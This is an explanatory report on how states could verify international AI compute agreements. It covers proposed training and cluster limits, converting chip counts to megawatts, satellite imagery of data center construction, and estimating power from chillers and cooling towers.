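# Verifying AI Compute Agreements by Satellite, Power Meter and Cooling Inspection

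## What would an agreement on AI compute limit, and why can megawatts stand in for chips?

An AI compute agreement between states limits the size, number or use of AI computing facilities. Developers train an AI model by running a program that adjusts the model's internal numbers, billions of them or more, until the model performs its tasks well. The largest training runs use thousands of specialized chips for months. The data centers that house these chips draw tens to thousands of megawatts of electricity and release nearly all of it as heat. A foreign government can measure signs of this power use from the power lines, cooling equipment and warm exhaust air, even though nobody can see the training run itself from outside the building.

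The verifier is the party that checks compliance, and the inspected state is the party whose compliance it checks. In an agreement between two rivals, each would play both roles. No AI compute agreement was publicly in force in early December 2026. The United States and China agreed in September to open a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Their presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November ended with a promise of more cooperation and no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement of it. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan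 of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

So the limits discussed below come from researchers' drafts, and no government has adopted them.

### What a verifier has to catch

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe two violations in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. An unauthorized data center is one that breaks the agreed rules on size, networking or location, or that its state has not declared. An unauthorized training run may take place inside a legal facility. They say warnings of a violation should be reliable and come before the cheating state gains a meaningful advantage.

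Limits on facility size and limits on training runs call for different evidence. A facility's size is physical and lasts for years, while a training run is only one use of machines that could spend the same month answering customers' questions. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it would be difficult to tell from power consumption alone what chips are doing if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise it. Power readings are therefore much better suited to catching an oversized facility than a forbidden run.

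A site is declared if its state has reported it under the agreement and undeclared if it has not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses this division in its framework, which requires the verifier to account for the use of the data centers it knows about and to establish that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. At a declared site, the verifier has an address and a claimed size, and it needs to take measurements. To find undeclared sites, it has to search a whole country full of factories, warehouses and ordinary data centers that also draw power and give off heat. A method that works well for measuring declared sites can therefore work badly for finding undeclared ones.

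Verification methods also differ in how much cooperation they need from the inspected state. National technical means, an arms control term, are ways of monitoring another state without its consent or access to its territory, such as satellites. Wasil and colleagues include remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence in this category. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and developers need the inspected state's permission. Wasil and colleagues put methods that need special hardware, such as chips that report their own location, in a separate group.

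A verifier can monitor electricity use without permission, by obtaining grid data through espionage, or with permission, by negotiating a meter at the substation of a declared site. It can also check cooling either way. A satellite can photograph the fans on a roof, but reading the rating plate on a pump takes an inspector.

Some of the researchers who have studied verification most closely give priority to other methods. Scher and Thiergart would track AI chips and their supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". They give four reasons: new distributed training techniques let many smaller data centers work as one; covert data centers may be hard to find; chips are closer than buildings to the activity the agreement regulates; and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. They add that in practice a verifier should both track chips and look for secret data centers.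 Baker and colleagues class satellite images among the less robust mechanisms that could supplement their six main layers of verification, but one of those layers includes power meters inside data centers.

These judgments seem right for a complete system, but chip tracking begins from an inventory that the inspected state has largely supplied. Inspectors can use power and heat measurements to check that inventory without relying on purchase records.

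### Proposed limits

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft sets its limits in FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses.

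Under the draft, states would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to be reported in advance and approved in writing by on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, would have exceeded the ceiling, since its training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and computing operations are easy to define and count.

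The draft would also require any cluster with more than the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared site open to inspection. States would have 120 days to find and consolidate such clusters and would update their register at least every 90 days. Chips in separate places would count as one cluster if fast links joined them. States would also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers in declared facilities, which would make power meter readings easier to interpret because less of the load would come from other equipment. Scher and colleagues describe many of the draft's numbers as best guesses that need further study.

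In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a different scheme, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, which the group recommends rather than predicts, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its best-known threshold is a share of the world's chips. The summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a joint regime that tracks 98.5% of chips through audited "whitesites", while Friedman's critique, *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, puts the share at about 99%. The plan leaves room for a great deal of new computing capacity. One participant in the online discussion preferred a variant that relies on heavily restricting the supply of compute, and guessed that this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

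Under a coverage target, a state may build as much compute as it likes if it declares nearly all of it. The size of a declared site then matters mainly for checking that the declaration is honest, and the verifier's main concern is undeclared compute. Friedman objects that such a system would still depend on trust in the first declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. Outside physical evidence would be most useful where the system depends on that trust.

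Baker and colleagues propose overseeing "large-scale" compute use, by which they mean thousands of AI chips used for several months, but they don't propose a ceiling. This oversight would let states attach rules to the resulting models, such as requiring a safety test before wide release.

These thresholds are set in operations, chips or shares of chips. A verifier outside the facility cannot count any of these directly, but it can measure megawatts, so it needs a way to convert megawatts into those units.

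### The units

A training limit is measured in FLOP, which is an amount of computation. The size of a facility is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is a speed, or in a number of standard chips. The two units are easy to confuse.

The usual standard chip is the H100, and one H100-equivalent (H100e) is computing capacity equal to the peak performance of one H100. Peak performance depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number, because shorter numbers are quicker to process. Scher and colleagues define the unit as 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks data centers, uses 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. The two definitions agree for the H100 because halving the length of the numbers doubles its speed. A chip with a different ratio between its 8-bit and 16-bit speeds would count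 for more under one definition than under the other, so a treaty would have to choose one definition.

Details like these can change a declared total by a factor of two. Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", a mode that doubles the number but does not apply to most work, so Epoch AI halves those figures. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 chips, but when people in the industry speak of 50,000 GB200 chips, they usually mean 50,000 B200s. A reader who took them literally would count 100,000 B200s.

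IT power is the electrical power drawn by servers and network equipment. Facility power is all the electrical power the data center draws, including cooling and losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. A site with a PUE of 1.3 uses 0.3 watts for cooling and other overhead for each watt its IT equipment draws.

Operators mostly publish PUE as an average. Epoch AI cites averages of 1.09 across Google's data centers in 2025 and 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more, the latter from the Uptime Institute. Estimating a facility's size requires peak PUE, the ratio at full capacity, which should be slightly higher than the average because cooling works hardest on hot days. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators.

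### From chips to megawatts

The conversion takes two steps:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Server power per chip covers the AI chip and its share of the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server. The factor of 1.14 adds the IT equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI based this factor on conversations with experts and Nvidia's reference design for one rack-sized server. It applies the same factor to all chips, so the figure is a sensible average but may be somewhat off for any particular building.

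If each H100 accounts for about 1.28 kW of server power, 100,000 of them need 128 MW. Multiplying by 1.14 gives about 146 MW of IT power. The facility then draws about 175 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, or about 205 MW at 1.4. The 1.28 kW figure is a working assumption, and if real servers drew 10% less, the site would too.

How much training could such a site do? At full speed, 100,000 H100s perform 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real training runs never reach full speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose they achieve 40% of it, a fraction known as utilization. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the total is

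9.9 × 10^19 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

or a hundred times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. The site would pass that ceiling in about seven hours. In 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use, the same chips could perform up to twice as many operations for much the same electricity. MIRI's draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher, so a state could not stay under the limit by changing the number format.

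The same arithmetic works at other sizes.

| H100 chips | IT power | Facility power | FLOP in 30 days at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23 kW | 28–33 kW | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 1.8–2.0 MW | 10^24 |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 18–20 MW | 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 146 MW | 175–205 MW | 10^26 |

The top row is MIRI's largest unmonitored cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to do a run of 10^22 FLOP, but that holds only if the chips run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the run takes 18 days. Either way, the cluster draws about 30 kW, too little to notice in an office block's electricity bill.

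The limit in the second row is harder to verify. About a thousand H100s, drawing 2 MW, could complete a run of the forbidden size within a month. About 80 chips, drawing around 150 kW, could do it in a year, and a satellite would not find them. MIRI's draft therefore relies on locating the chips themselves, with power monitoring as one aid among several. Megawatts can stand in for chips when the limit applies to facilities of tens or hundreds of megawatts, or to training runs of 10^26 FLOP, which would take tens of thousands of H100s to finish within a few months.

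A verifier will usually have to work backward from power to chips. A facility that draws 200 MW could hold about 114,000 H100s if its peak PUE is 1.2, and about 98,000 if it is 1.4, which is a tolerable error. Estimating operations from energy is less reliable. Wasil and colleagues think it should be possible to get a reasonable approximation of the FLOP a data center has performed from the energy that reaches it, but warn that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. In the example above, 30 days of IT power come to about 105 million kWh, or roughly 10^18 FLOP for each kWh, but that figure assumes the example's 40% utilization. Chips that wait on each other still draw power, so a badly organized run can use the same electricity for half the operations. The meter reading therefore gives only an estimate of the operations the site could have performed.

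### Why the electricity leaves as heat

Most industrial plants put part of the energy they use into products that leave the site. An aluminum smelter, for example, stores some of it in the metal. A data center produces information, which carries away almost no energy.

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat. Inside a chip, each operation charges and discharges many microscopic circuits, which warms the wires and transistors. The finished model is a pattern of stored bits that holds a negligible amount of energy. Power supplies and transformers lose a few percent of the electricity as heat, and fans and pumps move air and water, whose motion friction also turns into heat. The rest becomes a little light in the optical fibers and some noise. Because energy is conserved, a site that takes in 175 MW has to get rid of 175 MW, and if it stopped doing so, its servers would overheat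 within minutes. Tanks of chilled water can delay the release for some hours, but they cannot reduce the total.

The heat that a data center's cooling plant must remove is between its IT power and its facility power. It includes heat from the servers, power supplies and lighting, but not most of the heat from the cooling machinery, which is released outdoors. Epoch AI can therefore estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment. A state that builds its own power plant and stays off the public grid can keep its electricity use out of the grid's records, but its data center must still remove the same amount of heat.

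### Why a cap in megawatts loosens

Server power per chip, or more exactly the power needed for each unit of computing capacity, is the awkward term in the conversion because it keeps falling. Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good example because its buildings have similar power capacities but their opening dates, some still planned, span more than four years. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, the site holds an estimated 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power. Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, which would be about four and a half times the computing capacity on two thirds more power.

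Taking the differences between Epoch AI's successive totals shows what each building adds.

| Building | In operation | IT power added | Capacity added | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e | 1,410 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e | 3,850 |
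| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e | 5,080 |

The fifth building would have ten times the capacity of the first on the same power. The last two rows deserve some caution because the land for those buildings was cleared but empty in May 2026, and Epoch AI infers which chips are at the site from what it knows about Google's stock and from when each building opens. Across the three buildings already in operation, capacity per megawatt also rose, but more slowly, reaching 2.8 times its starting level in a little over two years, or growing by nearly 60% a year.

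If an agreement had capped this site at its present 237 MW, Google could replace the chips in the three existing buildings with those Epoch AI projects for the fifth and reach 1.2 million H100e, six times what it has today, with no change in the power meter reading. If computing capacity per megawatt kept rising at the pace seen across the three operating buildings, the cap would have to fall by more than a third every year to hold total capacity constant.

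A verifier who measures the power of an unfamiliar building faces the same uncertainty. A load of 79 MW could mean 40,000 H100e or 400,000, depending on which chips are in the racks, and the uncertainty about PUE is small by comparison. Knowing when the building was constructed and which chips the state can get narrows the range. In late November 2026, the most advanced Nvidia processor that Chinese buyers could obtain under license was the H200, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. As long as American companies have access to more efficient chips, equal caps in megawatts would give the United States more computing capacity than China, and Chinese negotiators would probably object.

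Better algorithms let a developer get more out of each operation, which loosens a compute limit whatever unit it uses. MIRI's draft sets its ceiling low partly for this reason and pairs it with restrictions on research. In a comment thread on Plan A, one reader argued that researchers would probably discover a learning method efficient enough to reach superhuman ability on modest hardware, whatever happened to the giant data centers. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having large amounts of compute for experiments. Neither gave data, but if the second reader is right, a cap on facilities would also slow algorithmic progress, and if the first is right, the cap would do little more than delay superhuman AI.

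The improvement in chips is easier to plan for. An agreement could lower its megawatt cap on a fixed schedule, though its drafters would have to guess the efficiency of chips not yet designed. Or it could set the cap in H100e, and the verifier could use the power reading to test whether the declared number of chips is plausible. The verifier would then need inspectors or records of chip sales to establish which chips are in the building.

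## What can satellite photographs show about a data center?

A verifier has to know what stands on a site and how far construction has progressed before it can estimate how much power the site draws. It can learn most of this from ordinary satellite photographs, which specialists call electro-optical images. The sensor records reflected sunlight in visible and near-infrared wavelengths, and the image looks like a photograph taken from an airplane.

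*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published in 2026 by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), is a useful public guide to these images. FAS is a US research organization that also uses satellite images to study nuclear facilities. The report follows two data centers, one under construction in the United Arab Emirates and one operating in Memphis, Tennessee. Its author had earlier helped Epoch AI annotate satellite images, so agreement between FAS and Epoch AI is not fully independent confirmation.

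### Pixel size, price and cloud

How much an analyst can see depends on resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. The table lists the resolution thresholds that FAS and Epoch AI use and, at each one, the number of pixels that would cover a site of 100,000 square meters, about 14 soccer fields.

| Pixel width | Pixels on the site | What an analyst can recognize |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,000 | Cleared land, new roads, large buildings, finished roofs |
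| 50 cm | 400,000 | Substations, rows of generators, gas turbines, cooling towers |
| 30 cm | 1.1 million | Small fans on individual cooling units |

The 10-meter images are free and come from Sentinel-2, a European program whose satellites pass over most land about every five days. Companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell the sharper ones. FAS gives prices from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent high-resolution image of one site costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Google Earth shows older high-resolution images for free, but the user cannot choose the date.

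These sums are small for a building that costs billions, and a verifier doesn't need many images. Google started clearing land for its Omaha campus in November 2021, and Epoch AI's record of the site up to May 2026 contains five high-resolution pictures.

Clouds and smoke block a satellite's view. A verifier may wait weeks for a clear picture of a rainy region. This delay hardly matters for a project that takes two years to build, but the verifier could miss something that lasts only a few days, such as a delivery of equipment.

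### How to tell a data center from a warehouse

From above, both are large pale boxes with flat roofs. Epoch AI looks for three features that together set an AI data center apart.

- Cooling equipment stands around the building or on its roof, because the servers give off more heat than equipment inside the walls can usually handle. It looks like rows of rectangular units with fans on top, and the fans sometimes appear as dark holes.
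- Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along the building. They look like identical shipping containers without fans, sometimes with exhaust stacks.
- A substation brings in power from the grid. In the United States it is typically a gray slab covered with transformers, steel frames and cables. In China a plain building often covers it, though cables still come out of the sides.

According to FAS, a big building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse rather than a data center.

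No single feature identifies a data center, since hospitals also have generators and factories also have substations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the visible signs fade as a facility shrinks. A 10 MW data center fits into about 2,000 square meters and typically needs cooling towers, which shed heat mainly by evaporating water, or large water-cooled chillers (refrigeration machines). Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual enough to justify a closer look. At 1 MW, the standard designs use air-cooled chillers, the same long boxes found at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kW, the whole facility fits into a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioners.

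Some large sites also lack the usual signs. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors, yet it has no obvious fans outside. Amazon cools these buildings differently and isn't trying to hide anything. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack. Until then, an analyst who searches only for fans will miss some very large collections of AI chips.

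### Watching a site go up

Satellite photographs work best for tracking construction. FAS lists the stages an analyst can follow: site clearing, layout of the data halls, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, then the cooling plant and substations, and finally commissioning. The sites tracked in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, counting projected dates. A verifier that checked every month might notice the start of construction up to a month late, which would leave about eleven months before even the fastest of these sites reached 1 GW. That should meet Wasil and colleagues' demand for early warning.

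The early stages of construction are visible even in free images. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* measured how green the ground looked in Sentinel-2 pictures over several years. At nineteen sites, a detectable break in greenness marked the start of construction, and fourteen sites lost substantial vegetation. Presumably some of the others stood on land that was already fairly bare. A state that converts an existing building skips most of the visible stages. xAI did this openly in Memphis, where it put its Colossus data center into a former Electrolux factory. The only large changes left to photograph were the power and cooling equipment outside.

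The FAS study of Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, compares a company's announcements with satellite photographs. On 15 October 2024 Khazna, a data center builder, said it had broken ground on a 100 MW facility with 20 halls of 5 MW each. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports the claim, showing the outline of the site and a dark line across it. A sharper image taken a month later shows that the line was the start of a paved road.

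On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. A photograph from 3 April shows bare ground in the eastern part of the site, where builders had not yet laid the foundations. Photographs from 28 May and 10 June show what look like concrete slabs going down over the foundation layer, and the steel was only nearing completion on 22 August, so very fast work in the 18 days before the announcement does not seem to explain the discrepancy. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". The start date also slipped. Khazna first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but its April release gave December 2026 for the end of the initial phase.

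Khazna seems to have exaggerated its progress, whereas a state breaking a cap would want to understate its own. A verifier can check for either by comparing dated images with the declared schedule.

FAS suggests that an analyst could also estimate the number of server rows from photographs of the foundations taken before the roof covers them. If that works, a verifier should collect images of a declared site from the first day of construction, because satellites cannot photograph the foundations once the roof is on.

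It is much harder to see whether a finished building is running. At the Vineland Data Center, drone photographs from March 2026 showed a 50 MW building with all its rooftop cooling in place. Its reported start date was October 2025, but SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* judged from heat measurements that it was not operating. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in the result. Still, a photograph of the fans alone could not have shown whether the building was running.

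### The turbines at Colossus

At first, Colossus needed more electricity than the local grid could supply, so xAI brought in gas turbines. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, obtained photographs taken from a small plane. According to FAS, the photographs showed 35 turbines. From directly above, this type of turbine has a round exhaust stack, a square air filter and a shape like a mushroom cap, while the backup generators nearby are plain boxes.

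FAS calls this a clear violation because it understands that xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. The other public accounts don't fit that understanding well. The Shelby County Health Department issued its permit for 15 permanent turbines on 2 July 2025, months after the photographs. The Southern Environmental Law Center complains in *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) that xAI had installed all 35 turbines without any permit. Wittenberg (2025), in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines*, also reports that the permit came only after months in which xAI ran as many as 35 turbines.

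Shelby County's Air Pollution Control Board seems never to have ruled on whether xAI's temporary turbines could lawfully run without a permit. According to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper, more than 30 of them had run under a 364-day provision, and the health department told the paper's readers in July that xAI had met all the applicable rules. Opponents appealed, arguing that the department's reading of the law would let anyone install any number of turbines without written approval or public notice (Tennessee Lookout, 2025). The board ended the appeal on 15 December 2025 by six votes to one. Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies appeal over xAI's turbine use* (2025) gives the ground as "mootness", meaning that there was no longer a live dispute to decide. By then, WREG reported, xAI said it had decommissioned all the temporary turbines.

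The lawyers kept arguing about which turbines counted even after the photographs showed how many there were. An AI compute agreement could lead to the same dispute if it limited generators or cooling units without specifying whether temporary equipment was included.

A satellite image from 19 October 2025 showed 12 turbines, within the permitted 15. FAS thinks satellite images could have provided the original count too. That matters between rival states because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, a government can bar foreign aircraft from its airspace.

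An analyst roughly estimated the power supply at Colossus from its substations. In July 2024 the local utility had published an annotated image that listed one substation at 8 MW and a planned one at 150 MW. A third, which appeared later, was about as large as the planned one, so FAS inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's announcement of another 150 MW for the site. However, the estimate depended on a published figure for a similar substation next door, and it covered the power available to the site rather than the amount in use.

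### What stays under the roof

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, argued that satellite images do little to track its spread. As FAS summarizes their case, an analyst cannot easily tell from the images how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they consume. FAS concedes that chips can't be seen from orbit, but replies that the images still allow an independent check on visible equipment and construction progress, as well as a broad estimate of capacity.

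Both sides can be right, because they have different tasks in mind. If an agreement capped computing capacity in H100e, Heim and Pilz's objection would be serious. Epoch AI usually has to infer a site's chips from the owner's chip stock and the site's opening date, as it did for Google's Omaha site. One of its entries, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, listed 110,000 Nvidia chips as operating at a site because "turbines look connected up" and because of Elon Musk's earlier tweets. A state trying to hide a site would not publish such information. If the agreement instead limited the number of large sites or halted new construction, the verifier would not need a chip count, and FAS's position would be stronger. For power, much depends on how accurately an analyst can estimate megawatts from fans and cooling towers.

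Satellite photographs also may not show whether a data center does AI work at all. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of the electricity used by data centers went to other kinds of computing. That share has probably fallen since, but a verifier that inspected every large data center would still spend much of its time in buildings with no AI chips, some of which would house classified government networks. Newer AI chips often need liquid cooling, which might look different from outside, though Scher and Thiergart expect a determined state could disguise the difference.

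### Finding a site nobody has declared

In both of FAS's cases, the analyst knew the address before looking at any images. FAS considers satellite photographs poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch, because recent images are harder to obtain, sites change little after completion, and even very large buildings may look too generic. The same limit applies to *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), which uses images and building footprints to confirm sites, but also requires a known type of operator and a reported or inferred capacity in the tens of megawatts.

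Epoch AI usually learns of new data centers from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, then looks for them in satellite images. A New York Times article alerted it to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, and it knew that some were in Madison County. Its researchers scanned images of the county until they noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by chance. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites that they had not known about. When they can't find a site in the images, they look for an address in permit documents.

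The news article had narrowed the search from a continent to a county. Without such a tip, the verifier has to look everywhere. At $15 per square kilometer, one set of images of China's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost about $144 million, and images sharp enough to show fans would probably cost several times that. A government could afford it, and the largest powers have their own satellites. It is harder to decide which of the many large buildings in those images to examine more closely. Scher and colleagues note that the power lines to a big data center are easy to see, but they compare them to the lines that serve aluminum smelters and desalination plants, so an analyst who followed power lines would find plenty of those too. Baker and colleagues think satellite images would help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites, which would let the verifier resolve doubtful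 cases.

Epoch AI's database of data centers found through this kind of search began in November 2025 with 13 American sites. Epoch AI estimated that they held about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. On 3 December 2026, it estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the capacity of each site is also an estimate.

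The 46% figure is the share of computing capacity that the database covers, not the chance of finding a secret data center. The database consists mostly of sites whose owners announced them, applied for permits or at least made no effort to keep them out of the news. A state hiding a facility would remove those clues, so in this respect the figure overstates the chance of detection. But it also leaves out some computing that nobody tried to find, because Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, mostly includes those that open in 2024 or later, and sets a lower minimum size for foreign sites than for American ones. Since the figure measures capacity rather than the number of buildings, a single giant site can raise it more than dozens of small ones. To learn the detection rate against a state that hides its sites, researchers would have to test analysts on sites that somebody had tried to conceal.

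### Automated search and radar

Software could check far more buildings than human analysts can. FAS describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual, since it would need a large number of training images and would have to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. There has been at least one small trial, using an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

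Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with about 10,000 H100s. If the 10 MW is facility power, the conversion in the previous section gives 4,900 to 5,700. Either way, the result suggests that a program can pick out buildings far smaller than the giant campuses in the news. They warn that the 10 MW threshold comes from a single analysis and assumes no deliberate concealment.

A search also depends on the false alarm rate, the share of innocent sites that a method wrongly flags. If a classifier examined a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false leads. That is roughly the number of data centers above 10 MW in the world, which an estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts at between 335 and 1,325. Analysts could probably dismiss many of the false leads with a sharper image, but not all.

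Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and in any weather, including cloud. Metal structures return strong echoes, and an analyst can compare two passes over the same place to detect changes in the ground or a building. The review *AI and Remote Sensing for Resilient and Sustainable Built Environments* (2025) lists studies that used radar to map damage in Beirut and to monitor bridges over long periods. None of the long-term monitoring studies used AI models, and the review suggests this may be because of long processing times and the need for expertise.

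The closest comparison for automated radar detection of data centers is the detection of offshore platforms. *Deep learning-based object detection of offshore platforms on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (Spanier, Hoeser and Kuenzer, 2025) describes a program trained to find oil and gas platforms and similar structures in free European radar images. A platform is a bright object on dark water, whereas a data center usually stands among other metal-roofed buildings. FAS leaves radar for future research. Radar would most likely be used to fill gaps in a construction record when cloud hides a known site for weeks, since it can show that a steel frame has gone up but not what the building is for.

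## What do chillers and cooling towers reveal, from above and on inspection?

A data center needs enough cooling equipment for its full load, and most of that equipment has to stand outdoors. An analyst can count the fans in a satellite photograph and estimate the building's power from them, usually to within about 40%. Pipes of water carry the heat away from the servers, so an inspector on site can estimate the power much more accurately by calculating the heat from the water's flow and temperature.

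### From the chip to the outside air

A rack is a cabinet of servers about two meters tall. In non-AI data centers, a rack commonly draws about 10 kW, and large fans and air conditioners can cool it. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws over 100 kW. Air absorbs heat too slowly to cool it, so modern AI data centers use liquid, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Coolant flows through metal plates on the chips, leaves the rack and passes its heat to a separate water loop, which carries the heat out of the server room. Designs differ mainly in how they then cool the water.

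An air-cooled chiller, usually an outdoor box, moves heat from the water into a refrigerant, and fans pull outside air over the coils that hold the refrigerant. A water-cooled chiller moves the heat into another loop of water. That water runs to a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and cools the rest. A dry cooler has no refrigeration. Its fans blow outside air past pipes of warm water, so it works only while the air is cooler than the water needs to be. An air-cooled condenser looks like a dry cooler, but its pipes hold refrigerant from a machine that may stand indoors.

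| Equipment | What an analyst can see from above | Heavy water use |
|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Long box with a grid of small fans | No |
| Water-cooled chiller with cooling tower | Clustered towers with a few large fans; the chiller is usually indoors | Yes |
| Dry cooler | Array of fans | No |
| Air-cooled condenser | Array of large fans, easy to mistake for cooling towers | No |

Some sites, such as Colossus in Memphis, have both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI also mentions discharging the hot water into a river, but this can harm wildlife, and the Clean Water Act regulates it in the United States. A site on a riverbank or coast that discharged its hot water this way might need no outdoor fans.

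### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI turns a photograph into a power estimate in four steps. Its analysts identify the type of cooling equipment. They count the units and the fans on each one, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. They enter these figures into a statistical model, fitted to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products, which predicts the capacity of one unit. Chillers and cooling towers have separate models. Then they calculate:

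IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Multiplying the result by peak PUE gives facility power.

The cooling overhead corrects for heat that comes from power supplies and lighting rather than IT equipment. As a rule of thumb, *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*, by the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes 60–80% of a data center's non-IT electricity to cooling and the rest to electrical losses, lighting and offices. A site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.4 uses another 40 MW, of which 8 to 16 MW goes to things other than cooling, so the overhead would be about 1.08 to 1.16. An error in this overhead matters far less than an error in the capacity of each unit.

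SemiAnalysis also notes that switching to liquid cooling can raise a building's PUE while lowering its total power use, because the fans inside servers generally count as IT equipment. An analyst who uses a PUE from an older building may therefore get the facility power slightly wrong.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these dimensions, Epoch AI estimates 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, about 30 MW per tower. A permit document contains an independent figure, a nominal water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. Engineers conventionally count 3 gallons per minute as one cooling tower ton, which is 15,000 BTU per hour, or 4,396 watts. The permit's flow therefore corresponds to

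144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

which is within 1% of the estimate from the fans.

The match is less conclusive than it looks because the convention assumes that the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C) in the tower. If it cooled by only 3 °C, the same flow would carry about 114 MW. The convention also assumes that a fifth of the total heat comes from the chillers' own motors.

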